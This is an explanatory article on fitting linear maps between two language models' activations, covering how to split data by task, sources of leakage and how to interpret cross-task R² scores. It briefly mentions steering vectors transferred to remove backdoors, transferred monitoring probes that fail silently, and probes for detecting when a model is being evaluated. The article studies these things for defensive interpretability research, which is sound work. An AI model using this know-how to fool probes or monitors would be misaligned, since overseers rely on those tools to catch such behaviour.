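# Why an alignment learned between two models' representations can hold within one task and fail on another

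## What a map between two models is, and the failure to be explained

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate steps, and each step produces a vector of numbers that researchers can record. These vectors are the network's activations, also known as its representation of the input. By running two models on the same inputs, researchers can fit a simple function that predicts one model's activations from the other's. That function is a map between the models. The source model supplies the activations that go in, and the target model is the one whose activations the map predicts. (Papers also say teacher and student, or sender and receiver.)

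Maps of this kind often predict well on new examples of the task they were fitted on but fail on a different task. A task here means a set of inputs that share subject matter, format and the position in the text where researchers read the activations. Anyone using a map needs to know whether it translates between the two models in general or only within one task, and a good score on new examples of the original task does not show which.

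### Why two models have no common coordinates

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. A small Llama model has 16 layers and a large one has 80. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. Its value at one token after one layer is the activation that most maps take as input or are meant to predict.

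Two models often have residual streams of different lengths. Llama-3-70B uses 8,192 numbers per token and Llama-3.2-1B uses 2,048, so nobody can copy a vector from one into the other. Equal lengths would not help much, however, because the individual numbers have no fixed meaning. *SliceGPT* (2024), a paper on compressing language models, relies on this fact. Take a layer that computes the update F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is some nonlinear function. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, so that QᵀQ = I. Now replace W_in with W_in Qᵀ, replace W_out with Q W_out, and feed the layer Qx in place of x. The layer computes

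Q W_out σ(W_in Qᵀ Q x) = Q F(x),

which is the old update in rotated form. If an engineer makes the matching change throughout the network, the outputs stay the same for every text, yet all the activations consist of different numbers. There is a technical exception. LayerNorm, a common rescaling step, subtracts the average of the coordinates and so breaks the exact symmetry. But as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, an engineer can rewrite such a network in an equivalent form where the symmetry holds.

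In theory, nothing in training favors storing a piece of information at coordinate 17 over spreading it across a thousand others, and two training runs will store it differently. The abstract of Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that individual coordinates do have some special significance in real models, and tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. But even if each model has some preferred axes, nothing aligns them with another model's, so the correspondence has to be learned from data.

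### Collecting paired activations and fitting the map

The data for a map are pairs. A researcher picks a layer in each model, runs both models on the same text and records one activation from each. Since models differ in depth, many researchers choose layers by relative position, for example three quarters of the way up in both. They usually read the last token of the prompt, where the model has already processed everything before it. This also avoids having to match tokens one by one between models that split text differently. The inputs need no labels. After n prompts the researcher has n source vectors x and n target vectors y, and looks for a matrix W and a constant vector b such that

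y ≈ Wx + b.

Each number in the predicted target activation is a weighted sum of the numbers in the source activation, plus a constant. The matrix of weights can rotate, stretch and drop directions, and the constant accounts for the difference between the two models' average activations. (Strictly, a function with a constant is affine, but most papers call it linear.) A more flexible function would usually fit better, but Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, give a reason not to use one: it could warp each region of the space separately and force a match between representations that are not really compatible.

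The standard way to find W and b is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on large weights. It minimizes the sum of the squared prediction errors plus λ times the sum of the squared entries of W. The penalty is needed because W can have far more weights than the data can determine. A map from Llama-3-70B to Llama-3.2-1B has about 16.8 million weights, 8,192 for each number it predicts, and some of the maps in *Thinking in Different Spaces* were fitted to only 200 questions. With so few examples, infinitely many matrices fit the data perfectly, and most of them would predict new examples badly. The penalty favors smaller weights, even if they fit the data slightly less well. Researchers either fix λ in advance or choose the value that best predicts examples left out of the fit.

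The map W goes only from the source model to the target. To go the other way, researchers fit a second map with the models' roles exchanged. This second map is not the inverse of W, and W has no inverse when the two models' activations have different lengths.

### What people use maps for

One use of such a map is to compare two networks. In model stitching, a researcher connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a learned map. If the joined network still performs well, the two networks had compatible representations at the join, apart from any differences the map can correct. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study from 2015 that joined two vision models in this way, one trained to recognize objects and the other to recognize places, and found that the joined model still performed well.

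A second use is to save work. Researchers who study a model's internals build tools such as probes, which turn an activation into a score (for example, how positive a review is), and steering directions, which they add to the activations to change what the model does. Each tool belongs to one model and often takes labeled examples to build. A map lets researchers carry the tool over to another model. A steering direction v becomes Wv, and the constant b drops out because v is a difference between activations. A probe needs the reverse map, which approximates the source activation x from the target activation y as My + c. If the probe scores x as wᵀx, then the score is roughly wᵀMy plus a constant, so the target model's probe is Mᵀw. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses both rules with maps fitted on neutral text that had no concept labels. In *Activation Space Interventions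 Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) carried steering vectors between models of the same family (Llama, Qwen or Gemma) to make a model refuse harmful requests and to remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off.

The most ambitious use is communication, where one model passes its internal state to another instead of text. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (Zhang and Xin, 2026) tested this with two small models on multi-step reasoning questions. The translated activations pointed in almost exactly the right direction (cosine similarity near 0.97, where 1 is perfect), but inserting them into the receiving model did not improve its answers.

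Generality matters most in monitoring. Suppose a company carries a trusted probe from one model to a new one to detect some property in the new model's inputs. The probe will return a number for every input, even where the map fails, and the number alone doesn't reveal the failure. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, carried a sentiment probe between 110 ordered pairs of models through maps fitted only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. The carried probes classified 57.5% of film reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% for the target models' own probes. Testing on new arithmetic problems could not have revealed this failure, though running labeled reviews through the target model could have. Avoiding that labeling is a large part of why people carry probes.

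### Why researchers expected one map to be enough

The hope for a general map rests on the idea that capable models end up representing the world in similar ways. The best-known version is Huh, Cheung and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They suggest several reasons for this: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation if one exists, and deep networks tend toward simple solutions. They also infer that a simple function should be enough to convert one aligned representation into another. *Thinking in Different Spaces* starts from a similar assumption, that two models compressing the same regularities of language should differ by little more than a change of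 coordinates.

Most of the evidence for convergence comes from other kinds of tests, though. Huh and colleagues took a set of inputs, found each input's nearest neighbors in each of two models' representations, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. They did not fit a map and test it on new tasks. Between language and vision models, the overlap rose with the language model's capability but only reached 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they left open whether that counts as strong or weak alignment. They also limited their argument to models trained to do many things well.

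Later work has disputed how much of the trend is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that similarity scores rise by chance when models have wider activations, or when researchers search more pairs of layers for the best match. They estimated the chance level by shuffling which input went with which, then corrected for it. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two models' whole tables of similarities between inputs. After the correction, its correlation with language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to one another, but find little evidence of convergence on the overall layout. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the trend in CKA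 when researchers apply it to a maximum over layers, so convergence of the overall layout remains an open question.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds newer evidence for the optimistic view. It compares language models in coordinates built from the network's derivatives. At a late layer, a pure rotation mapped word vectors from one model to the other at least as accurately as a ridge map in 49 of 56 pairings of models from different families. Rotation did worse on ordinary activations in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, where maps restricted to rotation predicted the target's activations less accurately than a constant guess would, even within one task.

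Whether or not different models' representations converge, similarity on one set of inputs does not imply that one map works for all inputs. Suppose the source activation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the target activation has one, y. On the first task, x₂ is always zero and y = 3x₁. Any map y = 3x₁ + kx₂ then fits perfectly, whatever k is, and ridge regression will choose k = 0. New examples of the first task also have x₂ = 0, so the within-task score is excellent. On a second task where x₂ varies, however, the choice of k changes the map's predictions.

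- If the true relation is y = 3x₁ + 5x₂ everywhere, a general map exists and the fitting data simply could not reveal it.
- If the relation on the second task is y = −3x₁, with x₂ irrelevant and varying independently of x₁, no single linear map fits both tasks, and more data will not produce one.

The within-task score is identical in the two cases. Neighbor overlap has a similar limitation. If one cluster of inputs is rotated relative to another, most inputs keep their nearest neighbors, but a single linear map may no longer fit both clusters. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* reports a CKA of 0.84 between real models at mid-depth over a pool of nine kinds of questions, yet most maps fitted on one kind did worse than a constant guess on the others.

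### The failure and its possible causes

*Thinking in Different Spaces* shows the failure most clearly. It fitted maps for 20 pairs of models on a test of truthful answers to general questions, then measured each map's R², the share of the variation in the target model's activations that the map predicts. The maps averaged about 0.34 on held-out questions from the same test, but about −3.8 on arithmetic word problems. An R² below zero means that a map predicts worse than always guessing the average activation.

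The failure may come from the fitting data. If the source activations on the new task vary in directions that barely varied during fitting, the data barely constrained how the map handles those directions. In that case, a map that works across tasks may well exist, and fitting on broader data should help to find it.

Alternatively, the map may have fitted the task rather than the other model. This is a particular danger with task-loss matching, in which researchers adjust the map until the joined network gives right answers, rather than training it to reproduce the target's activations (direct matching). On a ten-way classification task, for instance, the map only has to send each input somewhere that the later layers will classify correctly. It can do this without preserving much else that the source model represents. The remedy is to change the objective used to fit the map.

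The two models may also agree only in part, representing one task in corresponding ways and the other in ways that no single linear map can reconcile. Broader data would then reveal the mismatch but not remove it.

Several of these causes can operate at once, and a negative R² does not show which are present. *Thinking in Different Spaces* took the collapse as strong evidence that verbal and arithmetic reasoning occupy separate subspaces inside the models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, the same three researchers and two colleagues instead traced failures of this kind to the data used to fit the maps.

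## Splitting the data by task

A random split of one dataset puts the same subject, style and format in both the training and test sets. To find out whether a map works on other tasks, a researcher has to leave whole tasks out of the training data and test the map on them.

### The test, step by step

1. Choose the tasks, at least two and preferably many more, and list every way in which they differ.
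2. Divide each task's items into a fitting set and a test set before computing anything. Keep duplicates, translations and rewordings of an item on the same side.
3. Fix the layers, the token position and the rule for choosing the penalty λ, looking only at fitting items.
4. Run both models on all the items and record the paired activations.
5. Fit one map per task, with the same number of items each time.
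6. Test every map on every task's test set. Put the scores in a table with a row for each fitting task and a column for each test task.
7. Refit the maps after shuffling which target activation goes with which source activation. The shuffled maps show what score the method produces when there is nothing to learn.

The diagonal of the table holds the within-task scores, and the other cells hold the cross-task scores. The fairest comparisons are within a column, because every score in a column comes from the same test items. Comparing scores along a row mixes how badly the map transfers with how hard the new task's activations are for any map to predict.

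Many researchers repeat the test across pairs of models, but pairs that share a model are not independent evidence. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong and colleagues therefore estimated uncertainty by resampling models instead of pairs, which made the intervals two to three times wider. Likewise, a hundred pairs of models tested on two datasets provide only one comparison between tasks.

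### Five ways to choose the fitting data

The sizes in this table follow the nine-task study in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, which used all five splits.

| Split | Fitting data | Test data | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, within a task | 600 items from task A | Other items from A | Does the map predict anything beyond the items it was fitted on? |
| One task to another | 600 items from A | Items from B, then the reverse | Does this map transfer to this task? |
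| All tasks but one | 600 items from each of eight tasks | Items from the ninth | Does a broadly fitted map work on a new task? |
| Mixture | 600 items from each of nine tasks | Other items from each task | Can one map serve all these tasks? |
| Size-matched mixture | 600 items spread over nine tasks | Other items from each task | How does a varied fitting set compare with an equally large narrow one? |

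The random split is the easiest test, so a map that fails it is not worth testing further, but passing it can mean very little. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (Shlomi, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a score falls as the split gets stricter. The study involved one model instead of two, but the splits work the same way. The researchers trained a small network to predict how a language model's representation of a planning puzzle changes after an action. The network ranked 128 candidate states, and its score was how often the true next state came in the top five. Guessing would manage this 3.9% of the time.

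Under a random split, the network succeeded 99.7% of the time. On new problems from a familiar type of puzzle, it succeeded 54.6% of the time. When trained on eight types of puzzle and tested on a ninth, it succeeded 9.2% of the time, and when trained on one type and tested on another, 6.6%. Part of the drop from 99.7% to 54.6% comes from harder wrong answers among the candidates. But the random split was also very easy, since predicting that nothing would change scored 73.7% on three of the puzzle types.

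The most direct way to measure transfer is to fit a map on one task and test it on another. The test should be run in both directions, since a map may transfer better one way than the other. If the map fails, a different map might still work on the second task. Transfer may also succeed only because the two tasks are similar. In the grid of puzzle types that Shlomi and colleagues tested, the best transfer was 22.3%, from a ferry puzzle to a delivery puzzle, both of which involve moving objects between places.

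Leaving one task out comes closest to how people would use a general translator, which they would fit on the data they have and then apply to something new. The result depends heavily on which task is left out. *Latent Undertow* (2026) ran this test on probes with 29 datasets of prompts. The standard deviation of the probes' accuracy was 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with about 0.01 under ordinary cross-validation, where random portions of the pooled data take turns as the test set. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which tested classifiers for malicious prompts, found that ordinary cross-validation overestimated performance on new datasets by 8 to 16 percentage points on average, and by 1 to 25 points on individual datasets. Because an average hides this variation, researchers should report the score for each held-out task. They should also check whether the fitting data contain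 a task closely related to the held-out one, which would make the test easier than it looks.

A mixture asks whether one map can handle several known tasks together. If it does about as well as the separate single-task maps, then the tasks do not demand conflicting maps. This doesn't show that the map is general, because one large matrix can contain several task-specific maps. Suppose the source activations for task A and task B vary in completely separate directions. Let P_A and P_B be the projections onto those directions, and W_A and W_B the two single-task maps. Leaving constants aside, the combined map

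W = W_A P_A + W_B P_B

gives exactly the same predictions as W_A on task A and as W_B on task B. For a third task that uses other directions, it predicts nothing useful. Only a held-out task can expose this.

The full mixture in the table also contains nine times as much data as a single-task set, so any advantage it has could come from quantity alone. The size-matched mixture removes that difference, but it has only about 67 items from each task, so a low score on one of those tasks may reflect the small number of items. In the nine-task study, the full mixture reached an R² of 0.47 and the size-matched one reached 0.27.

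To find out whether variety helps on new tasks, a researcher can fit one map to 600 items from a single task and another to 600 items spread over eight tasks, then test both on a ninth. *REVELIO* (2025), which estimates people's mental workload from body signals and eye movements, made this kind of comparison. It defined the benefit of diversity as the mixture's score minus the score of a single source of the same size. When the single source was a driving task, diversity raised the score on all three other tasks by 0.25 to 0.51, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the two targets with reported figures, though, the mixture had little or no advantage over the best single source for that target (−0.044 to +0.015). Variety may help mainly because nobody knows in advance which single source would be best.

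### What can change between two tasks

Two datasets usually differ in several ways at once, such as subject, prompt template (the fixed wording around each question), answer format, length and the token at which researchers read the activations. So a failed transfer does not show which difference caused the failure.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain et al., 2026) shows how easily a split meant to separate kinds of reasoning can separate datasets instead. The researchers ran Qwen3-14B on 250 problems from each of three datasets, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each kind came from its own dataset, so a probe that only recognized the dataset would also have scored 100%. For example, a probe could have picked out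 the abductive problems by their two answer options, since the others had four.

The researchers then predicted the activations from the dataset, number of options and response length, subtracted that prediction, and ran the probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%. They concluded that the probe had detected format rather than reasoning.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The dataset label and the reasoning label divided the problems in exactly the same way, so subtracting everything the dataset predicts also subtracts any real difference in reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may remove genuine signal, and suggest subtracting only the number of options and the response length in future work. The result still shows that 100% accuracy was not evidence of separate reasoning modes. Likewise, if a map fitted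 on logic puzzles fails on science questions, researchers can't attribute the failure to the kind of reasoning unless they hold the format constant.

A related confound turned up in Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, a study of five small language models. A question's position in a representation shared by the models seemed to predict whether one of them, Pythia, would answer it correctly. The nearest neighboring question had the same outcome 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But Pythia had answered none of the 24 arithmetic questions correctly and 21 of the 24 factual ones, so the position only had to reveal the type of question. Among the factual questions alone, the figure was 83% against a chance level of 77%, which is within the range of luck. (With only three wrong answers in that group, the check could hardly have detected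 a real signal either.)

Other studies have changed one factor at a time, and their results suggest that several factors matter. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) kept the statements the same and added an instruction asking the model to judge whether they were correct. Probes trained without the instruction often did worse with it, especially on factual statements and less so on arithmetic. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) kept the format fixed and changed the subject. It selected a set of neurons for each subject and measured how much the sets overlapped. Sets from two samples of the same subject overlapped by 40 to 57 percentage points more than sets from different subjects, for both multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

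Changing where in the text activations are read can also amount to changing the task, even if the question stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps on data that included 600 science questions. These maps did poorly at transferring a tool that reads the activation after both a question and a candidate answer, even though that tool is used on science questions from the same dataset.

The cleanest way to separate the effects of two factors is to test every combination of them. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) did this for probes meant to detect whether a model is being evaluated. Such probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and casual requests from ordinary use, so a probe can score nearly 100% from format alone. The study therefore included all four combinations of format (benchmark or casual) and context (evaluation or ordinary use). It also matched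 the texts for length and removed giveaways such as an "Answer:" field.

The same design works for maps. A researcher could write history questions and arithmetic questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version, and fit the map on the multiple-choice history questions. Testing it on open-ended history changes only the format. Testing it on multiple-choice arithmetic changes only the subject, provided the questions are about the same length. If the map scores well on both tests but poorly on open-ended arithmetic, it fails when subject and format change together. Token position is simpler to test, because the researcher can keep the same texts and read the activations at a different token.

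### Leakage

Leakage happens when information about the test items is used to fit the map. It makes the map look more general than it is, and random splits are especially prone to it.

The most obvious form of overlap is an item that appears in both the training and test data. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but near-duplicates are harder to spot. Shlomi and colleagues note that under their random split, a puzzle move that recurs in several plans can end up in both sets. Translations of the same item cause the same problem. The nine-task study of maps used parallel English and Spanish questions, and kept both versions of each question on the same side of the split. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained separate probes for Chinese and English for this reason. Its invented scenarios also fell into eight types with recurring content, so it held out one whole type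 at a time.

Researchers who take several activations from one text face a similar problem, because neighboring tokens can have almost the same activation. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) measured the effect with probes that read a model's estimate of a hidden, slowly changing process. For one process, R² was 0.88 when the test positions were scattered at random among the training positions, but 0.64 when they formed a continuous block and 0.74 when they came from a different sequence. The effect was usually much smaller. Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median fell only from 0.986 to 0.970 with a continuous block and 0.976 with a different sequence. This kind of leakage inflates scores most when the probed quantity changes slowly.

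Preprocessing can also leak test data into the fit. Before fitting, researchers often subtract an average, rescale the activations or keep only the directions in which they vary most (principal component analysis, or PCA). Each step has to use the fitting data alone. An early version of the analysis by Gabriel and colleagues computed the PCA on all the texts, including the test texts, and this raised accuracy by 0.007 to 0.019. In a cross-task test, subtracting the new task's average activation before applying the map already uses data from that task. This may be sensible in practice, since it needs no labels, but the score is then for a map adapted to the new task.

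Researchers can also leak information from the test items by trying several combinations of layers and reporting the one that scores best on those items. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong and colleagues report a best R² of between 0.62 and 0.68 for every pair of models, picked from 16 combinations in this way. Such figures are useful for describing where alignment is strongest, but they overstate the R² someone would get by fixing the layers in advance. For a cross-task claim, researchers should choose the layers using the fitting tasks, or a spare task excluded from the final score.

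### TruthfulQA against GSM8K

The collapse in *Thinking in Different Spaces* comes from a two-way test of this kind, with five source models and four targets forming 20 pairs. The sources were Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the code-specialized Granite-8B. The targets were Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3-mini.

The tasks were TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions about health, law, history and popular misconceptions, and GSM8K, which has arithmetic problems. For each pair of models, the researchers took activations three quarters of the way through each model's layers, fitted a ridge map on 200 questions from one dataset, and tested it on 100 held-out questions from the same dataset and 100 from the other. They then swapped the datasets and repeated the procedure.

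The average R² of the TruthfulQA maps fell from 0.343 on their own dataset to −3.831 on GSM8K. Transfer failed in the other direction too, with the GSM8K maps falling from 0.256 to −1.729. Every one of the 20 pairs had positive scores within both tasks and negative scores across them, in both directions. Averaging the published scores over the five sources gives a figure for each target:

| Target model | GSM8K map on GSM8K | TruthfulQA map on GSM8K | TruthfulQA map on TruthfulQA | GSM8K map on TruthfulQA |
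|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.211 | −2.634 | 0.378 | −1.131 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.225 | −8.053 | 0.398 | −3.020 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.302 | −2.785 | 0.307 | −1.210 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.285 | −1.854 | 0.291 | −1.556 |

The within-task score does not predict how badly a map will fail on another task. Maps into Qwen2.5-1.5B have the best average score within TruthfulQA but by far the worst when applied to GSM8K. The source model makes little difference to the GSM8K scores, which range from −7.9 to −8.2 for maps into Qwen2.5-1.5B and from −1.8 to −1.9 for maps into Phi-3-mini. This suggests that the size of the negative score depends partly on how the target's activations are spread out, which directly affects R².

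The paper's abstract gives an R² of about 0.50 for TruthfulQA, well above 0.343, but the two numbers come from different experiments. The 0.50 is an average over all 20 pairs and all 16 combinations of layers, using 70% of the questions (about 570) for fitting. The 0.343 comes from one combination of layers and 200 fitting questions. More fitting data usually helps, and shallower layers are easier to predict. In the group's later nine-task study, within-task R² was 0.64 a quarter of the way up the models and 0.39 at three quarters. The differences in fitting data and layers therefore both favor the higher figure, although the paper does not separate their effects. The right baselines for the cross-task scores are 0.343 and 0.256, because they come from the same experiment.

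The researchers also tested whether choosing different layers would make the transfer work for one pair, Mistral-7B to Qwen2.5-1.5B. The cross-task score was negative for all 16 layer combinations. The TruthfulQA map's average score on GSM8K ranged from about −11.5, with the target's layer halfway up the model, to −3.1, with it near the top. Shuffled maps, which had learned nothing about which activations belong together, scored −0.274 within TruthfulQA and −0.218 within GSM8K.

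The experiment held several things constant. Both datasets used the same template ("Question: … Answer:"), the activations came from the last token in every case, and the researchers scaled all of them to the same length. But besides the kind of reasoning, at least four things changed:

- the subject, from general knowledge to everyday quantities
- the length and structure of the text, from a brief question to a small story with a question at the end
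- the vocabulary, with far more numerals and units in GSM8K
- the expected answer, from a short phrase to a number reached in several steps (the researchers let the models write up to 50 tokens for TruthfulQA and 100 for GSM8K).

The last difference may matter more than it seems. At the token after "Answer:", a model is preparing the first word of its reply, and replies to the two datasets begin very differently. The experiment shows convincingly that maps fitted on one of these datasets fail on the other, but it therefore cannot establish Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that the difference between verbal and arithmetic reasoning is the cause. Arithmetic questions as short as TruthfulQA's, or factual questions embedded in a story, would have helped to distinguish between the explanations.

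### A graded test on five models

Gabriel and colleagues came closer to changing one thing at a time. They used four transformers (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B) and Mamba-1.4B, a state-space model that does not use attention. They wrote 200 short texts in ten categories, such as facts, questions, logical reasoning, computer code and non-English text, and later wrote another 200 to check their results. For each text, they averaged the model's final-layer activations over all tokens.

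The researchers gave each model its own function into a common space, rather than fitting a separate map for every pair. The function uses PCA to reduce each activation to 100 numbers, then rotates these to line up with the average of all five models. To score the result, the researchers placed a held-out text in the space using model A and counted the retrieval as correct if the nearest text placed by model B was the same one. This is more lenient than R², because a translated activation only has to land closer to its partner than to the other candidates. With 32 candidates and a chance level of 0.03, the average accuracy across the 20 ordered pairs of models was 0.91 on the first set of texts and 0.93 on the second.

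These figures come from random splits within eight categories, all in ordinary English. The researchers then tested the alignment on kinds of text that were not used to fit it, with ten items of each kind. Each retrieval had ten candidates of the same kind, so chance was 0.10.

| New content | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|
| Commands and bare lists | 0.90 |
| Ordinary prose with many numbers | 0.81 |
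| Mathematical expressions | 0.30 |
| Notation with many symbols but fewer numerals | 0.24 |

Commands and lists have an unfamiliar form but familiar words, and the space handled them well. It failed on mathematical expressions, which could have been due to either the numbers or the symbols. Two follow-up tests tested these separately. Accuracy stayed high with many numbers in ordinary prose but collapsed with many symbols. Subject and sentence form alone therefore don't explain the failure, and neither does the presence of numbers. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that the boundary lies roughly between ordinary vocabulary and symbolic notation, but they stress that ten items per type are too few to establish exactly where it is.

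The right candidate may also be harder to pick out among symbolic texts, even with a good translation. The candidates always came from the same kind of text, and ten strings of symbols may resemble one another more than ten commands do. A fair baseline would be the accuracy on new symbolic texts after fitting on other symbolic texts.

The researchers ran that comparison for code and non-English text. When the fit included neither category, accuracy on them was 0.45. Adding examples of both raised accuracy on held-out examples of them to 0.84, while accuracy on the original eight categories fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. Most of the failure on code and non-English text therefore came from leaving them out of the fitting data, and one shared space could align all ten categories almost as well as it had aligned eight. But the 0.84 doesn't measure how well the alignment would work on other kinds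 of text missing from the fit. The researchers report no such refit for mathematical notation, so we don't know whether more data would repair that failure too.

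## Reading the scores

The number of candidates determines the chance level for retrieval accuracy. R² is harder to interpret on a new task because a value such as −3.8 depends on both the map and the spread of the test task's activations.

### How R² works on a new task

Let yᵢ be the target model's real activation for item i, ŷᵢ the map's prediction, and ȳ the average real activation over the test items. Then

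R² = 1 − Σ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / Σ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖².

The numerator is the sum of the map's squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared errors from guessing ȳ for every item. In a cross-task test, ȳ is the average for the new task, so the map is compared with a guess based on information that was not in the map's fitting data. Armstrong and colleagues use this definition in their nine-task study.

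R² has other definitions, and Alexander, Tropsha and Winkler (2015), in *Beware of R2*, tried to clear up the resulting confusion among chemists who predict the properties of compounds. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, instead compare a model with the average of its fitting data. Their derivation assumes that new data have the same expected value as the fitting data. The choice of definition hardly matters if this is true, because guessing the average of n fitting items gives an expected squared error of (n + 1)/n times the variance, which is only 0.5% above the variance for 200 items. The assumption fails between tasks, and the two definitions can then give very different scores.

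Suppose the target's activation is a single number, with an average of 0 on task A and 2 on task B, and a variance of 1 on both. The table shows how five sets of predictions would score on task B.

| Prediction for each item of B | Mean squared error | R² against B's mean | R² against A's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's mean | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The midpoint of the two means | 2 | −1 | 0.6 |
| A's mean | 5 | −4 | 0 |
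| The true value minus 2 | 4 | −3 | 0.2 |
| The true value mirrored around B's mean | 4 | −3 | 0.2 |

The last two rows have the same score for different reasons. In one, the predictions miss only the offset between the tasks, while in the other, the average is right but every difference between items has the wrong sign. The documentation for *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, includes an example of such a reversal, in which predicting 3, 2, 1 when the true values are 1, 2, 3 gives a score of −3.

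Since activations have thousands of coordinates, researchers also need to state how they combined the scores across coordinates. The formula above gives more weight to coordinates that vary more. By default, scikit-learn computes R² for each coordinate and averages the results equally, so a nearly constant coordinate can dominate the average. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 100 and a mean squared error of 10, and another has a variance of 0.01 and a mean squared error of 1. Their separate scores are 0.9 and −99. The equal average is about −49, while the formula above gives 0.89.

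### Offset, scale and tracking

The mean squared error always splits into two parts. The first is the squared distance between the average prediction and the average real activation, which is the part of the offset that the map misses. The second is the error that remains once both averages are set to zero. McPhee and Walmsley, in *Misuse of coefficient of determination for empirical validation of models*, split the second part again, into an error of slope and a random error. After dividing by V, the variance of the test task's real activations, this becomes

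R² = r² − (s − r)² − ‖d‖²/V.

Here r is the correlation between the predicted and real deviations from their own averages, taken over all items and coordinates. The ratio s compares the spread of the predictions with that of the real activations, and d is the missed offset. When r is positive, r² measures how well the map tracks differences between items. The second term measures the error from making those differences too large or too small, and the third measures the error from the offset.

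The first two terms together cannot fall below −3 unless the predictions vary more than the real activations do. If a score is below −3, the predictions therefore miss the offset, vary more than the real activations, or both.

A map that learned only the TruthfulQA average would score well below zero on GSM8K if the two averages are far apart. In the example above, it would score −4. Armstrong and colleagues argue in *Thinking in Different Spaces* that the negative scores in the TruthfulQA and GSM8K result indicate "active geometric interference rather than mere uninformativeness", but the scores do not show that the maps did anything worse than learning an average.

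The published pattern fits an offset fairly well. For a map that predicts only its fitting task's average, the score on another task is −‖offset‖²/V, which doesn't depend on the source model. That would explain why all five sources gave almost the same score for each target. The offset is also the same size in both directions, so the ratio of the two cross-task scores should equal the ratio of the two tasks' variances. The variance of TruthfulQA activations should then be about 2.7 times that of GSM8K activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and about 1.2 times in Phi-3-mini. Anyone with the activations could check this, and if the measured variances are very different, an offset cannot be the whole explanation.

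A very low score also doesn't show that the predictions point the wrong way. Armstrong and colleagues interpret their lowest score, −8.17, as a direction nearly opposite to the correct one, but it means only that the mean squared error was 9.17 times V. They had scaled the activations to length 1, so V could be small if GSM8K activations lie close together. If V were 0.05, the mean squared error would be about 0.46. If the predictions also had length 1, their average cosine similarity with the real activations would then be 0.77, whereas opposite vectors have a similarity of −1.

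### Which baselines a cross-task score needs

Four baselines help to interpret a score on a new task:

- **The fitting task's mean.** Predict the average target activation from the fitting data for every new item. A map that cannot beat this has added nothing useful on the new task.
- **The overall mean.** Predict the average over all the tasks in the study. This is a harder baseline, because the average includes the new task.
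- **Shuffled pairs.** Refit the map on shuffled pairs. This baseline includes the noise that the fitting procedure adds as well as the average.
- **An untrained map.** Keep the map's form but give it random weights. This is mainly useful when the map is a neural network, whose structure alone might preserve some information.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, used the last of these. He trained small networks to translate between four pairs of language models, then checked whether the nearest of 20 candidates was the right one, where chance is 5%. For three of the pairs, the trained networks succeeded 45% to 50% of the time, and networks with random weights 5% to 15%. For the fourth, from Qwen2-0.5B to FLAN-T5, whose encoder processes text in both directions, the trained network scored 5%, the same as one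 with random weights. An untrained map is a less useful comparison for R², because random weights can produce predictions of any size.

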